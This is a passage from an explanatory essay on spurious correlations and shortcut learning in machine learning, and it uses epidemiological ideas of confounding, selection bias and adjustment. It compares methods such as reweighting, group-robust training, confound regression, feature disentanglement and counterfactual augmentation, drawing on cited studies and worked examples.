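The main objection is that in many tasks the label causes the input. Pneumonia causes the shadow on the scan, so a model that diagnoses pneumonia from the scan predicts a cause from its effect. Researchers call this anticausal prediction. Retouching the image to remove the shadow wouldn't cure the patient, so the shadow, like the marker, has no effect on the disease. Under Greenland and Robins's definition, the shadow's entire association with disease would count as confounding. In such tasks, whether a feature affects the label can't distinguish core features from spurious ones.

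One reply is that the label is often a judgement someone made after looking at the image. If a radiologist writes "pneumonia" on seeing a shadow, retouching the shadow beforehand would change the label. The same presumably applies to *DDB*'s example of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, since editing the hair would change what an annotator writes.

But annotators can respond to spurious features too. Qin, Li and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) that people may use the background colour to help label a digit that is too blurry to read. A radiologist who recognises a portable scan knows that the patient is very ill and may be more likely to mention pneumonia. The reply also fails if the label comes from a laboratory test or the patient's later death.

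Another reply places the core feature outside the image. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, assume that unobserved features cause the label and affect the image, while spurious attributes affect only the image. For pneumonia, the unobserved feature might be the infection itself. Curing the infection would change the diagnosis, while removing the marker would not. This restores a causal difference, but between things in the world rather than groups of pixels, and the model receives only pixels.

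A more promising reply is to turn the roles around and make the disease the exposure and the image the outcome. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, draw a suitable diagram. In their chest X-ray experiment, the disease is pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, and the spurious attribute is the patient's sex. Both affect the image, and a hidden cause connects them:

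effusion ← hidden cause → sex → image

Müller and Berens use "confounder" for both the hidden cause and sex. Both uses are defensible for the effect of effusion on the image, because adjusting for either variable closes the back-door path. A core feature is then a change in the image that the disease causes, and a spurious feature is associated with the disease only through a back-door path. In the two-hospital example, the shadow is therefore a core feature and the marker is spurious.

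The test fails if the label also causes the spurious feature. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, study a simple version with two variables, A and B, that together generate the input. A causes B, and a model trained to predict A may rely on traces of B. The two have no common cause. Portable X-ray machines are a realistic example, because pneumonia can make patients too ill to move, and the machine then leaves its own traces on the image:

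shadow ← pneumonia → portable machine

The shadow and the use of a portable machine are both effects of the disease, so the causal diagram has an arrow from the disease to each. The shadow depends on how the body reacts to infection, while the use of a portable machine depends on how a hospital organises its work. The two features therefore differ in stability, and perhaps in whether the designer wants the model to use them.

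*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that shortcuts can occur without confounders, as in the chain A → B → C. A model can predict B from C, but the prediction fails once someone changes C directly. B and C have no confounder to adjust for, so methods that only remove confounding wouldn't help.

### Selection without a common cause

The way someone collects a dataset can also link a feature to a label, even if neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Suppose a farming country and a desert country each supply 1,000 photographs. In the farming country's photographs, 90% show cows and the rest show camels, while 90% have grass backgrounds and the rest have sand, independently of the animal. In the desert country's photographs, 10% show cows and 10% have grass backgrounds, again independently.

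A picture editor receives 1,000 photographs of each combination of animal (cow or camel) and background (grass or sand). The editor prefers typical pictures and keeps 82% of the cows on grass and camels on sand, but only 18% of the other combinations.

| | Cow, grass | Cow, sand | Camel, grass | Camel, sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming country | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Desert country | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
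| **Both countries** | **820** | **180** | **180** | **820** |
| Sent to the editor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Kept by the editor** | **820** | **180** | **180** | **820** |

The two datasets have identical counts, so a classifier would learn the same rule from either. In each, 82% of the animals on grass are cows, compared with 18% of those on sand. In one, the country is a common cause of animal and background. In the other, the editor's decision is a common effect, or collider, of the two, and the dataset contains only the pictures the editor kept.

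An analyst who knows which country each photograph comes from can remove the association by comparing photographs from the same country. A similar comparison is impossible with the editor's pictures alone, because the association comes from the editor's selection and all of these pictures were kept. The analyst also needs the rejected pictures or the rates at which the editor kept each combination. With the rates, the analyst can weight each picture by one over its chance of being kept, which restores the count for each combination to 1,000 (820/0.82 and 180/0.18).

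Epidemiologists usually call the editor's influence "selection bias" and reserve "confounding" for common causes, but Greenland and Robins's definition covers both. Painting sand over the grass wouldn't turn a cow into a camel, so 82% of the pictures with grass would still show cows, and the whole 64-point difference is confounding. The editor's dataset has no confounder, though, because there is no other variable we could adjust for to remove the confounding.

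*Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) warns that text datasets can acquire associations in this way. A model trained on one may be wrong even about the population the texts came from, because it has learned associations created by how the dataset was assembled.

### Counterfactual invariance

If the diagram can't always identify the spurious feature, a designer can name it and require that changing it never changes the prediction. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, trace this definition to a 2021 paper by Victor Veitch and colleagues. Let X(z) be the input as it would be if the spurious attribute had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant if

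f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

with probability 1. A model that judges whether a film review is positive should give the same answer if someone replaces one actor's name with another and leaves everything else alone.

The condition must hold for each input, not just on average, because an average can hide individual effects, as it did with the heart transplants in Zeus's family. In an extreme example from Fawkes and Evans, a binary variable equals 1 in half of cases whatever the attribute's value, but changing the attribute always flips it.

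It's easy to replace an actor's name, but nobody can produce the scan a patient would have had at a different hospital. Researchers therefore look for a consequence of invariance that they can check in ordinary data. Fawkes and Evans prove that an invariant model's output is independent of the attribute given any set of variables sufficient to adjust for the attribute's effect on the output. They use the complete criterion from Shpitser and colleagues to find these sets, so the condition to check depends on the causal diagram.

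Take a model that reports only whether a scan has a shadow. It ignores the marker completely, yet in the pooled data from the two hospitals it reports a shadow on 42% of marked scans and 28% of unmarked ones, because more of the patients with marked scans are ill. Penalising the model for this difference would push it to ignore the lungs. Among sick patients, both figures are 80%, and among healthy patients both are 20%. Conditioning on disease closes the path

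marker ← hospital → disease → shadow

so the output should be independent of the marker among patients with the same label.

The correct condition is different if the core feature causes the label. Suppose two websites publish film reviews, half of which are clearly written on each site. The label is whether readers vote a review helpful. Readers of one site vote for everything, while readers of the other vote only for clear reviews. The name of the site appears in each text and is the spurious attribute:

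site name ← site → vote ← clarity

The vote is a collider on this path. Across all reviews, clarity is independent of the site's name, so a model that responds only to clarity passes an independence test on the whole dataset. But among the reviews that readers voted helpful, half of those from the generous site are clear, compared with all of those from the strict one. A test within each level of the label would therefore penalise a model that works as intended.

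Kaur and colleagues work out which independence condition is correct for diagrams in which core features cause the label. Independence over the whole dataset is correct if the attribute and the label share a cause, as on the two websites. Independence given the label is correct if the label causes the attribute or if selection depends on both, as with the picture editor. If the core features vary between environments, the condition must hold within each environment. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single condition is valid for all these diagrams, so a method that always enforces the same one must fail on some datasets.

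One experiment tested several conditions on photographs of toys whose lighting depended on the type of toy. The label (toy type) caused the attribute (lighting), and the toys differed between environments, so the theory requires independence given both the label and the environment.

| Independence between output and lighting | Accuracy in a new environment |
|---|---|
| Given label and environment | 85.4% |
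| Given label | 79.7% |
| Given environment | 76.2% |
| Over the whole dataset | 72.7% |
| None (ordinary training) | 65.5% |

Even the wrong conditions helped in this case, though accuracy fell below 40% when Kaur and colleagues enforced one of them too strongly. They also chose their settings using validation data from the test distribution, which a developer preparing for an unknown environment wouldn't have. To use their method, a developer has to specify how each attribute became associated with the label, and can learn this from the data only in special cases.

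A model can pass the right test without being invariant. If an output is positive half the time for both values of an attribute, changing the attribute could change the output on anywhere from 0% to 100% of inputs. Fawkes and Evans also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if it depends solely on variables that the attribute doesn't affect. An actor's name doesn't affect the rest of the review, so an invariant model can still use the other words. But if the author's sex affects every word, the only invariant model would usually give every text the same answer.

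### Adjusting for the spurious feature

Qin and colleagues also separate common causes from colliders, but they draw their diagrams differently. They start from the image, because a neural network extracts its features from it. Their main example is a version of the coloured digits used to test invariant risk minimisation, with shape as the core feature. If a hidden rule links colour to label, the diagram contains the path

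shape ← image → colour ← rule → label

Colour is a collider, so the path through it is closed and the effect of shape on the label is unconfounded. Adjusting for colour would create bias, as adjusting for the Pap smear did in the study of exercise and cancer.

Qin and colleagues think a different diagram describes the training of a classifier. It includes the network's internal representation of the image, which depends on both the colour and the true label during training:

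shape ← image → colour → representation ← label

They treat training as conditioning on the representation, which opens the path. Adjusting for colour closes it, so in this diagram the spurious feature acts as a confounder of the core feature and the label.

They prefer this account because ordinary training fails when the link between colour and label changes, which they think couldn't happen if the effect of shape were unconfounded. That doesn't follow, because an ordinary classifier uses colour as well as shape, and a hidden common cause is enough to make colour predictive. Their benchmark gains are also too small to be more than weak evidence for a particular causal diagram. They report that weighting examples to adjust for colour and similar features raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 72.3% to 73.4% with one training method, and from 74.0% to 74.8% with another.

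### Features that are necessary for the label

Some features that researchers call spurious should affect the prediction. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Models tend to associate the word "not" with contradiction, partly because the crowdworkers who wrote the examples often created contradictions by negating the premise. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that even a person needs to read the "not" to answer correctly. By contrast, replacing a director's name in a film review normally leaves the reviewer's opinion unchanged.

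They describe the difference with two probabilities from Pearl's work on causation:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature would change the label, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

The director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. The word "not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and admit that this definition arguably makes every feature in language spurious to some degree.

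The definition also gives an odd result for one of their own artificial tasks. A sequence of symbols has the label 1 if its first two symbols match or if it contains the symbol 2, but not both. If a sequence has the label 0 and no 2, adding a 2 after the first two symbols always changes the label to 1. The presence of a 2 is therefore perfectly sufficient and its spuriousness is zero, although they present it as a spurious feature. Adding a 2 can also change the label from 1 to 0, but the definition covers only examples that don't yet have the label 1.

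Their broader distinction still matters for testing. A tester can replace a director's name and check that the prediction stays the same. Replacing "not" should often change the prediction, so the tester has to keep the word and alter the rest of the sentence, which may create new problems.

Joshi and colleagues found this with another feature, word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. They tested RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on pairs with high overlap in which the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. It classified 93.6% of these pairs correctly in the standard data but only 56.2% in a special test set. The special set also used grammatical constructions that were rare in training, so the lower figure doesn't measure reliance on overlap alone.

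Joshi and colleagues attribute the association between "not" and contradiction partly to the word's effect and partly to confounding by the crowdworkers' habits. Greenland and Robins's formula can divide it differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of hypotheses containing "not" are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others, and that deleting the word would reduce the 80% to 10%. Then

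80% − 30% = (80% − 10%) + (10% − 30%)

The effect is 70 points and the confounding is −20 points, so confounding weakens the association. The effect is large because the crowdworkers put "not" where it would produce a contradiction. If adding "not" to the other hypotheses would raise their share of contradictions only from 30% to 35%, a model that had learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contained "not" would do badly on them. Its developers would have made the same mistake as the owners of the clean factory, who used the effect of dust on one workforce to predict its effect on another.

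## Do adjustment methods work on learned models?

Epidemiologists would adjust for a recorded variable, such as the hospital or the scanner, by matching, weighting or regression. Machine learning researchers have tried all three on trained models, and have also tried changing the network's internal representation and the images themselves. The results vary widely, and regression can make the problem worse.

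### Matching the test cases

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used matching to find out what a fracture detector had learned. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of them with a fracture, along with 5 facts about each patient, such as age and any recent fall, and 14 facts about how the hospital had handled the case, such as the scanner model and whether the order was a priority. Their networks predicted all of these facts from the image better than chance, and the scanner model perfectly. The networks predicted fractures from the image with an AUC of 0.78, but the 14 hospital facts alone predicted them better, with an AUC of 0.89.

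Badgeley and colleagues then tested the same fracture detector on four versions of the test set. Each version included all 207 test X-rays with a fracture and about as many without one, chosen in a different way each time.

| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

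The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the detector did no better than guessing. It had been relying on patient and procedure characteristics associated with fractures. Matching only on age and sex, a natural first choice, would not have revealed this.

To check whether matching simply makes the task too hard, Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a detector that another team had built with X-rays from Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 with random controls and with matched ones, so a model that detects fractures can still do well after matching. The Adelaide test was easier, because there were fewer variables to match on. The Adelaide model also used high-resolution images of the hip joint and trained on many more fractures, while the Mount Sinai model shrank the whole X-ray and summarised it in ten numbers. The Mount Sinai result therefore applies to one fairly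 weak model and doesn't show that networks in general can't detect fractures.

Reliance on such variables matters most when a doctor combines the model's score with the same information. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the score and the patient's details as independent evidence, and so counts some evidence twice. This reduced performance slightly, with an AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the details together.

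### Weighting the training data

Matching the test cases reveals a problem but doesn't fix it. The developer has to change the training to change what a model learns, for example by weighting the examples so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

In the pooled data from the two invented hospitals, 370 of the 1,000 patients with marked scans had the disease, compared with 130 of the 1,000 with unmarked scans. If the marker and the disease were independent, both numbers would be 250. The developer can therefore give each scan the weight

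weight = number expected under independence / number observed

A sick patient with a marked scan then gets a weight of 250/370, or 0.68, and a sick patient with an unmarked scan gets 250/130, or 1.92. The weights for healthy patients are 750/630 with a marked scan and 750/870 with an unmarked one. In the weighted data, 25% of patients in both the marked and unmarked groups have the disease. This calculation is much like weighting by a propensity score. Repeating the rarer examples has the same effect.

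The ideal model for the weighted data ignores the marker and gives every patient with a shadow on the lungs a 57% probability of disease. The ideal model for the original data gives these patients 70% if their scan has a marker and 37% if it doesn't. If doctors act on any probability above 50%, the original model misses every sick patient whose scan has no marker, while the weighted model catches 80% of them. Overall accuracy at the two hospitals falls from 83.5% with the original model to 80% with the weighted one.

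Researchers often judge such methods by worst-group accuracy. They divide the data into groups, usually one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. In the hospital example, weighting raises this figure from 0% to 80%.

### Waterbirds and group-robust training

The best-known test of worst-group accuracy is Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and three colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a network that got all of these wrong would lose 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy.

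Weights could balance the four groups, but each of those 56 pictures would have to count more than 60 times as much as a picture of a landbird on land. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with people who were very unlikely to receive the exposure they got. Sagawa and colleagues instead trained the network to do as well as possible in its worst group:

minimise, over models f, the largest value of (average loss of f in group g) over all groups g

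In practice, the algorithm increases a group's weight whenever the loss in that group is high, so the weights change during training.

With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was about 97% on average but only about 60% in its worst group. Group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy to about 77%, and to about 85% when combined with a strong penalty on large network parameters. The penalty matters because, without it, a big network can fit every training picture, including the 56 unusual ones. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so group-robust training has almost nothing left to improve.

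Later comparisons have been less favourable. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) tested methods on three sets of handwritten digits with misleading colours or textures, and on a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour was correlated with sex. The test data did not contain these misleading associations. Adding copies of the training examples that broke the pattern improved accuracy over ordinary training on all four sets, by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. Group-robust training was 16.6 points more accurate than ordinary training on one set of digits but 8 to 20 points less accurate on the other three sets. However, these figures are for overall accuracy, which group-robust training does not try to maximise.

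*Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) also found little benefit in a more recent comparison. It studied models that predict the sound of an event from a video, where the event's appearance is a misleading clue. The models were trained with several methods in two environments with different links between appearance and event. On test data without any link, the average squared error was 0.081 with ordinary training, 0.077 with group-robust training and 0.082 with invariant risk minimisation. But the errors were just as large on data like the training data, whereas ordinary training had an error of about 0.001 on such data in the study's simpler experiments. The models seem to have barely learned the task, so these results are weak evidence about whether group-robust training prevents shortcuts.

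### Regression can leak the confounder

Another common remedy is to remove a confounder from the input features by regression. For each feature, the researcher fits a linear regression that predicts the feature from the confounder, then subtracts the prediction. The model trains on the residuals. Accuracy should normally fall, because this removes some of the information that helped to predict the label.

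Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found a case where it rose substantially. They wanted to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings, using 6,016 features from 126 people. Depression often accompanies ADHD, and a good test should detect ADHD and not depression. In their data, a depression score correlated with the ADHD diagnosis at 0.61.

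| Speech features | AUC |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.71 |
| After removing age, sex, education and depression | 0.86 |
| After removing depression only | 0.91 |
| Shuffled between people, then after removing depression | 0.84 |

The last row shows the cause. Shuffling assigns each person's speech features to someone else at random, which removes any information about who has ADHD. The information present after the regression must therefore have come from the regression itself.

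For example, suppose a yes-or-no feature, coded as 1 or 0, is present in 50% of depressed people and 51% of everyone else. Because the confounder, depression, is also yes-or-no, the regression subtracts each group's average from the feature. Depressed people now have a value of 0.50 or −0.50, and the others have 0.49 or −0.51. Both groups now average zero, so a linear model can't use the feature to tell them apart. But a decision tree, which splits the data at chosen values, can separate 0.49 from 0.50 and identify every depressed person. If depression is associated with the label, the tree can also predict the label.

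Hamdan and colleagues demonstrated this leak with data on heart disease, in an extreme test where the "confounder" they removed was the label itself. Removing it raised a decision tree's AUC from 0.74 to 0.99 and shrank the tree from 117 nodes to 5. Their speech features were continuous, so the leak in that data had a different source. When a feature's distribution isn't normal, subtracting group averages can shift the groups' distributions relative to each other and make the groups easier to tell apart. Using many features makes the leak worse.

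*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) describes more familiar leaks, in which information about the test data gets into training. Keeping training and test data separate doesn't prevent the leak in the ADHD study. Hamdan and colleagues fitted the regressions on training data only, but they still used each test subject's depression score to calculate that subject's features.

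Regression doesn't have this problem in a typical epidemiological study, because the analyst estimates one effect in a model of a fixed form. Here the residuals go to an algorithm that searches for any pattern in them that predicts the label. In line with this, Hamdan and colleagues found that removing the label lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on ten standard datasets, but raised the accuracy of decision trees on eight of them and of neural networks on seven.

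A rise in accuracy doesn't prove a leak, since removing a confounder can also uncover a signal it had hidden. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports slightly better predictions from speech after removing sex, age and education, and infers that these variables leaked. The inference is plausible, because the study used many features and the three variables were strongly correlated with the scores, but the improvement was small. Repeating the analysis with shuffled features is a better check, though it can still miss some leaks, and Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that rules them out.

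### Separating features inside the network

Researchers can also try to separate the spurious feature from the other features a network extracts from an image. Müller and Berens compared several ways of doing this on three datasets. In their chest X-rays, 95% of the training images showed either a man with fluid around the lungs or a woman without it. In the other two datasets, the thickness of the pen stroke was correlated with the value of a handwritten digit, and an artificial filter with drusen, a kind of deposit in the eye.

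The network turned each image into four numbers. It used two of them to predict the disease and the other two to predict the patient's sex (or the stroke, or the filter). Training minimised

classification loss + λ × dependence between the two pairs of numbers

so that each pair would ideally contain information about its own task only. Müller and Berens tried three measures of dependence. They also tested adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to predict the patient's sex from the network's representation and the network learns to prevent it. Finally, they tested simple rebalancing, which repeats images of the rarer combinations, both alone and together with the other methods.

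The hardest test reversed the association, so 95% of its images showed combinations that were rare in training. The table gives the AUC for the main task.

| Training method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Separation by distance correlation, with rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
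| Separation by mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Separation by maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

The ordinary network did slightly worse than guessing on the chest X-rays, because it had learned to treat being male as a sign of disease. Müller and Berens conclude that the best approach combines rebalancing with separation. Their results on the eye scans support this, but their results on the chest X-rays, the only one of the two medical collections with a natural confounder, don't. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did about as well as any other method and took 2 minutes to train, compared with 52 for separation by mutual information.

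Separation by distance correlation failed on the chest X-rays without rebalancing, perhaps partly because the penalty conflicts with the data. When nearly all the patients with fluid are men, two pairs of numbers that correctly describe disease and sex will be strongly dependent, so the penalty is high even when both pairs are correct. Rebalancing removes this conflict. But separation by mutual information worked without rebalancing, so this can't be the full explanation.

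Müller and Berens also checked whether the separation had worked by trying to predict the patient's sex from the two numbers meant for the disease. On test data where sex and disease were not associated, they succeeded 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect its predictions. On the digits, after training with one combination of methods, they could predict stroke thickness from the numbers meant for the digit 98% of the time, yet the network had an AUC of 0.97 in the reversed test.

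All of these methods were given a single spurious feature that was already identified and labelled, which made the task easier. Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another shortcut when training removes the first. The methods also helped less when the spurious association was weaker. On the digits, none helped much unless the stroke matched the digit in more than 85% of cases.

### Making the missing pictures

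Instead of giving more weight to the few waterbirds on land, a developer could make more such pictures. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation. Reddy and colleagues explain it with a back-door path. In their coloured digits, something about how the dataset came about links shape to colour, and colour then affects the image and the prediction:

shape ← confounder → colour → image → prediction

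Choosing the shape or the colour independently of the confounder removes the correlation that the confounder creates between them. Many standard image augmentations don't do this. One popular technique pastes together patches from different images, but each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colour. On one dataset of digits, it lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 43.7%.

Reddy and colleagues used image generators to vary the digit separately from its colours. With a diffusion model, accuracy rose to 80.3% on the same digits, and by 21 to 24 percentage points on the two harder sets. With a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training on every dataset, so the method depends on how good the generated pictures are. The generators also had to learn from the training pictures that broke the misleading pattern, so the method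 needed some examples of the combinations it was supposed to supply.

Xu and colleagues avoided this by recolouring images directly. They gave each handwritten digit its own tone and, in training, its own colour. The network had to produce the tone from the picture. They added a penalty for any change in the output when the colour changed:

loss = prediction error + λ × (f(picture) − f(recoloured picture))²

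Training with the penalty enforces the counterfactual invariance described in the previous section. The ordinary network produced the right tone for 16% of randomly coloured test digits, and the network trained with the penalty did so for 93%. In a simpler simulation, adding the altered examples to the training data with their correct labels worked as well as the penalty.

The developer has to know which features to alter. In another simulation, the video contained three misleading features, each of which always matched the event. The error was 0.16 with no features altered, 0.20 with two altered, and 0.0001 with all three altered, because a single unaltered feature was enough for the model to keep using the shortcut. When each feature matched the event less reliably, altering just one removed most of the error.

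Results on a real model were less clear. Xu and colleagues took MMAudio, a model that generates sound for videos, and trained it further to keep its output the same when a video's colours changed. After this training, turning a video grey changed the category of the generated sound 54% of the time, down from 71%. But rotating the colours changed the sound as often as before. The model also responded less when videos were played backwards, which should affect the sound. The extra training seems to have made the model less sensitive to changes in general, including some that matter.

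### When the two rules always agree

If every sick patient had a marked scan and no healthy patient did, calculating the weight for sick patients without a marker would mean dividing by zero. Positivity fails here, as it does in the factory that never hires smokers. A model could learn to look for the shadow or for the marker, and if both rules give the same answers on every training example, the training data provide no basis for choosing between them.

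Xu and colleagues prove this for their video models. Let e be the event, n its appearance and μ(e) the average sound of the event. Suppose that in training each event always has its own appearance, so that n determines e. One rule recognises the event and outputs μ(e). The other looks up which event usually has the appearance n and outputs the sound of that event, μ(e′). In training e′ always equals e, so both rules have the same loss. If appearance is random at test time, the second rule has an additional expected error of

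average of (μ(e′) − μ(e))²

which is above zero unless all the events sound alike. More data of the same kind can't help, because the two rules agree on those data too. Making the network 400 times larger didn't help either.

They then varied the strength of the association and the length of training in a simulation with eight events and eight appearances. The table shows the error of an ordinary network on test data where appearance was random.

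| Training examples with the event's own appearance | 400 steps | 1,500 steps | 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the rest random) | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.0010 |
| 95% | 0.0099 | 0.0028 | 0.0012 |
| 99% | 0.0519 | 0.0216 | 0.0015 |
| 100% | 0.1046 | 0.1131 | 0.1320 |

Long training almost eliminated the shortcut when just 1% of appearances were chosen at random, but made it slightly worse when none were. A developer who stopped after 400 steps might conclude that the 99% and 100% cases are similar, although only the 99% case can be solved from the data.

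Results on real datasets are probably worse than the third row suggests. The simulation appears to have generated new examples at every step, so longer training also provided more exceptions. With 256 examples per step, a network in the third row would be trained on about 900 exceptions in 400 steps and over 13,000 in 6,000 steps. Longer training on Waterbirds repeats the same 56 waterbirds on land, which a network can memorise without learning to recognise the bird.

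Positivity can also fail in just part of a dataset. When Xu and colleagues tied appearance to four of the eight events and left it random for the other four, the network's test error was 0.049 on the first four and 0.0012 on the others. An average over the whole dataset would understate the error on the first four.

Recolouring can succeed where weighting can't because it adds an assumption from outside the dataset, that colour does not affect the right answer. An epidemiologist who uses a regression model to fill in a group with no data also relies on an outside assumption. The assumption about colour is easy to defend when the task is to recognise digits, but it would be wrong for diagnosing a rash, because the rash's colour can affect the diagnosis.

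### What counts as success

In the factories, smoking is a column in a table, so an analyst can match on it or include it in a regression. In an X-ray, the scanner's traces are spread across the pixels, along with the fracture. Badgeley and colleagues contrast this with studies of laboratory tests, where the order time and the measured value are separate inputs, so a researcher can leave one out. They also note that, as of 2019, the largest public medical image collections did not record the scanner or the hospital's procedures. To match or weight by such variables, a researcher must first recover them from the images or guess which ones matter.

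Unlike epidemiologists, who can't check an adjusted estimate against the true effect, machine learning developers can test a model on data they collect or construct so that the association is absent or reversed.

However, a model can be accurate on chosen groups and still give biased estimates, or even predict poorly in a particular place. At the third hospital in the earlier example, the original model led doctors to treat 260 people, 180 of them healthy. The model trained on weighted data gives the same 260 people a 57% probability of disease instead of 70%. That is still above 50%, so weighting changes no decisions there, although it greatly raised worst-group accuracy at the first two hospitals. The remaining error arises because the disease is rarer at the third hospital, and the developer could correct it by starting from odds of disease of 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 3.

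## Why models rely on spurious features they do not need

The model for the two invented hospitals had a reason to use the marker, because the shadow was an imperfect sign of disease. In other tasks, the core feature settles the label by itself. Someone who can see the bird in a Waterbirds picture doesn't need the background:

Pr(label | core, spurious) = Pr(label | core) = 0 or 1

The best predictor for the training population then ignores the spurious feature, and would do equally well if the backgrounds changed. Yet ordinary training produced a network that was only about 60% accurate on its worst group. The correlation in the data can't be the whole explanation, because a model could ignore it and still make no errors, so the learning procedure must also contribute.

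Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, made such tasks as easy as possible to find out why models still fail. In their tasks, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, a straight boundary separates the classes, and the spurious feature predicts the label correctly only most of the time. Earlier explanations had assumed that the core feature was noisy or harder to learn.

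### Simple features first

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues showed how strongly networks can prefer the easier feature. One of their datasets joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. A 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to classify the image. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, the easier feature, and replacing the photograph didn't change their predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the leading components of such networks respond to the photographs, so the networks may learn more from the photographs than their predictions show.

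Because the two halves always agree, this dataset gives no reason to prefer the photograph. Reliance on the easier feature is more puzzling when some examples contradict it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain it by treating learning as data compression. The best rule is the one with the smallest total

bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits needed per label

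where N is the number of examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "grass means cow" takes 100 bits to describe and a rule about the animal's shape takes 1,000. If the background is right 95% of the time, correcting its errors costs about 0.29 bits per label, while the shape rule costs nothing. The background rule is then the cheaper one up to about 3,100 pictures. If the background is right 99% of the time, it stays cheaper up to about 11,100.

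Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on coloured digits switched between features in the order this theory predicts. But the theory describes an ideal compressor and does not identify which step of training produces the preference. It also doesn't explain why a network would use a shortcut that is less accurate than the core feature and no simpler. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that simplicity explains which feature a network learns first, but not why a better feature doesn't replace it later.

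### The pull towards large margins

Code the labels as +1 and −1, and let the model's answer be the sign of a score. The margin of an example is its label times its score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The usual loss is

log(1 + e^(−margin))

The logistic loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, but it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps enlarging the margins after the model has classified every example correctly. If a straight boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent on a linear model gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier. Apart from its overall scale, this is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

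Here is a small example. Let c measure how cow-like an animal's shape is, positive for every cow and negative for every camel. Let s be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The score is w₁c + w₂s, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The least cow-like cow on grass in the training data has c = 1, and the least cow-like cow on sand has c = m. The camels are a mirror image, so only two conditions matter:

w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

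m·w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1

| m | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squares is 1 in every row. When the cows on sand are easy to recognise, using the background as well gives a smaller sum. All three classifiers label every training picture correctly. But the classifier in the last row gives a new cow on sand with c = 0.8 a score of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and labels it a camel, while the classifier that uses only shape would label it correctly.

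The cows on sand are likely to be easier to recognise because there are few of them. A thousand cows on grass will probably include some that are hard to recognise, while twenty on sand may not. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They found that the weights needed to separate handwritten digits grew with the number of examples, and suspected that this was because larger samples contain harder cases.

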